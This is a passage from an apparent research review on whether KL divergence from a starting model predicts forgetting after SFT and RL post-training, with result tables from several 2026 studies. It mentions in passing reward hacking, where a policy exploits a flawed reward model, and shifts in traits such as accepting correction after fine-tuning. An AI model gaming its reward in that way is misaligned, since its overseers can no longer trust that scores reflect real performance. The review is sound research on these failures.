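A policy with one curve can learn the new task only by moving away from the old one, and the SFT objective slows that move by stretching the curve across both tasks. A policy with two curves can move one and leave the other in place. But SFT data contains no examples of the old behaviour, so the model can still lower its loss by shifting probability from the old curve to the new one. The RL objective doesn't encourage this shift if its target includes both curves. For that case, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that the RL objective's effect on an already correct old curve becomes exponentially small as the distance between the curves grows.

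Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-curve case because they already have many different behaviours. Even in that case, RL also caused forgetting when they placed the new task further from the policy's second curve.

The simulation compares training objectives, each measured against an ideal target. It doesn't test which direction of KL from the starting model best predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues examined the forward direction separately by estimating KL(starting model || trained) on 100 evaluation examples. In this table, "self-SFT" means SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, while ordinary SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the KL and then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points:

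| Starting model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
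| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, RL had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six rows, the version of SFT with the larger KL forgot less. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. The Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after RL on puzzles and forgot nothing, while the Qwen model had a KL of only 3.0 after self-SFT on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

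Across all the models, methods and tasks tested, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. If the KL values are summed over whole responses, as their size suggests, differences in response length could explain part of the gap between tasks.

### Later tests of the link with forgetting

Other experiments in 2026 also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on synthetic news articles or biomedical documents. It then compared the per-token KL between the original and fine-tuned models, on the training data, with the loss of ability in instruction following and mathematics:

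| Model and training documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A larger KL went with more forgetting after training on news, but often with less after training on biomedical documents. Each correlation rests on only six observations, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the law in a more realistic setting.

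The size of the gap between SFT and RL is also in doubt. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tried to reproduce the forgetting that Shenfeld's group had reported after SFT, using Qwen2.5-7B on tool use and science questions. It closely matched the average score reported for the starting model (64.97% against 65.5%), but had difficulty reproducing as much forgetting, even with training settings chosen only for performance on the new task. The cause is unknown. Settings that gave similar improvements on the new task could also differ considerably in how much old ability they preserved. Comparisons of SFT and RL can therefore depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned SFT.

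The source of the SFT examples matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model also beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training task. This is compatible with the KL explanation, since text from a related model is probably closer to what the model would have written before training.

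### Measuring on the new task or the old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the new task, although forgetting is a change in the model's behaviour on old tasks. They did so because a language model can already do too many things to list. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL measured on the new task is reliable only when the new and old tasks are similar.

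One study trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. It chose tasks on which the starting models did poorly, because older benchmarks may have appeared in the pretraining data and so be easier to retain. RL caused substantial forgetting on this sequence. The usual KL penalty, KL(trained || reference) on new-task prompts, didn't prevent the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

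Luo and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, training lowers the average reward on an old task by at most the square root of half the sequence KL(old policy || trained), measured on that task's prompts. The proof uses the same inequality that limits changes in success rates. That inequality holds with the arguments in either order, so it is not a reason to prefer forward KL.

KL on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee. It could be zero even if the model's answers to old-task prompts had changed completely. The correlation in *RL's Razor* must therefore come from a regularity in how training changes neural networks, which may hold for only some pairs of tasks. A large KL on old-task prompts doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything, since the model may only have changed its wording.

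### Evidence for and against a single scale

The best evidence that KL measures training pressure on a single scale is that different training runs sometimes fall on the same curve when their effects are plotted against KL. This happened when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, and when Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and RL on ParityMNIST. In both cases, the runs shared a starting model and a task. When the optimization method changed from RL to best-of-n, or the task changed from puzzles to general knowledge, runs with the same KL no longer had the same effects.

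The KL at which a policy starts to exploit its reward depends on the quality of the reward model and how much feedback it received. How much the policy forgets at a given KL depends on how far changes on the new task carry over to old ones. A policy trained against a flawed reward model could have a KL large enough for serious reward hacking and still keep nearly all its earlier abilities. The hacking studies also mostly use KL(trained || reference), while *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* use KL(reference || trained), so their KL values aren't directly comparable even where they predict well.

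A single divergence figure can't show which behaviours changed. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 behaviours, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction. SFT shifted the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and RL by 1.53. The shifts under SFT ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and almost equal numbers of scores improved and worsened.

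Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced these shifts. In tests on two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest. The penalty also shrank some of the beneficial changes, so limiting the distance from the starting model reduces behaviour changes overall, whether good or bad.

### Whether the choice of baseline affects prediction

None of these studies varied the baseline while keeping the trained models, the prompts and the divergence fixed. Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues measured divergence from SFT models, while Aouad and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues measured it from instruction-tuned models. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether distance from the pretrained base model would have predicted reward hacking or forgetting any better.

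One result suggests that the baseline would matter for forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compared four instruction-tuned models with their pretrained base models and found that fine-tuning on documents did the most damage to the abilities that instruction tuning had improved most. The correlation between the gain from instruction tuning and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

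In a few cases, the instruction-tuned model scored lower than its base model, and further fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B's base model scored 56.5% and the instruction-tuned model scored 47.4%, which rose to 53.9% after training on unrelated news articles. The paper concludes that fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. If so, forgetting instruction tuning could increase a model's distance from the instruction-tuned model while reducing its distance from the base model.

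The base model can also help predict which material a model will forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 50,000 examples from its earlier SFT data. The model forgot most on the examples that the pretrained base model had given the lowest probability. Two models at the same distance from their SFT checkpoints might therefore forget different amounts, depending on how much probability their base models gave the SFT data.

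Researchers who still have the models from an earlier experiment could test the choice of baseline directly, without new training. They could compute each trained model's reverse KL from both the SFT model and the base model, then check which better predicts the observed forgetting or loss of gold reward.
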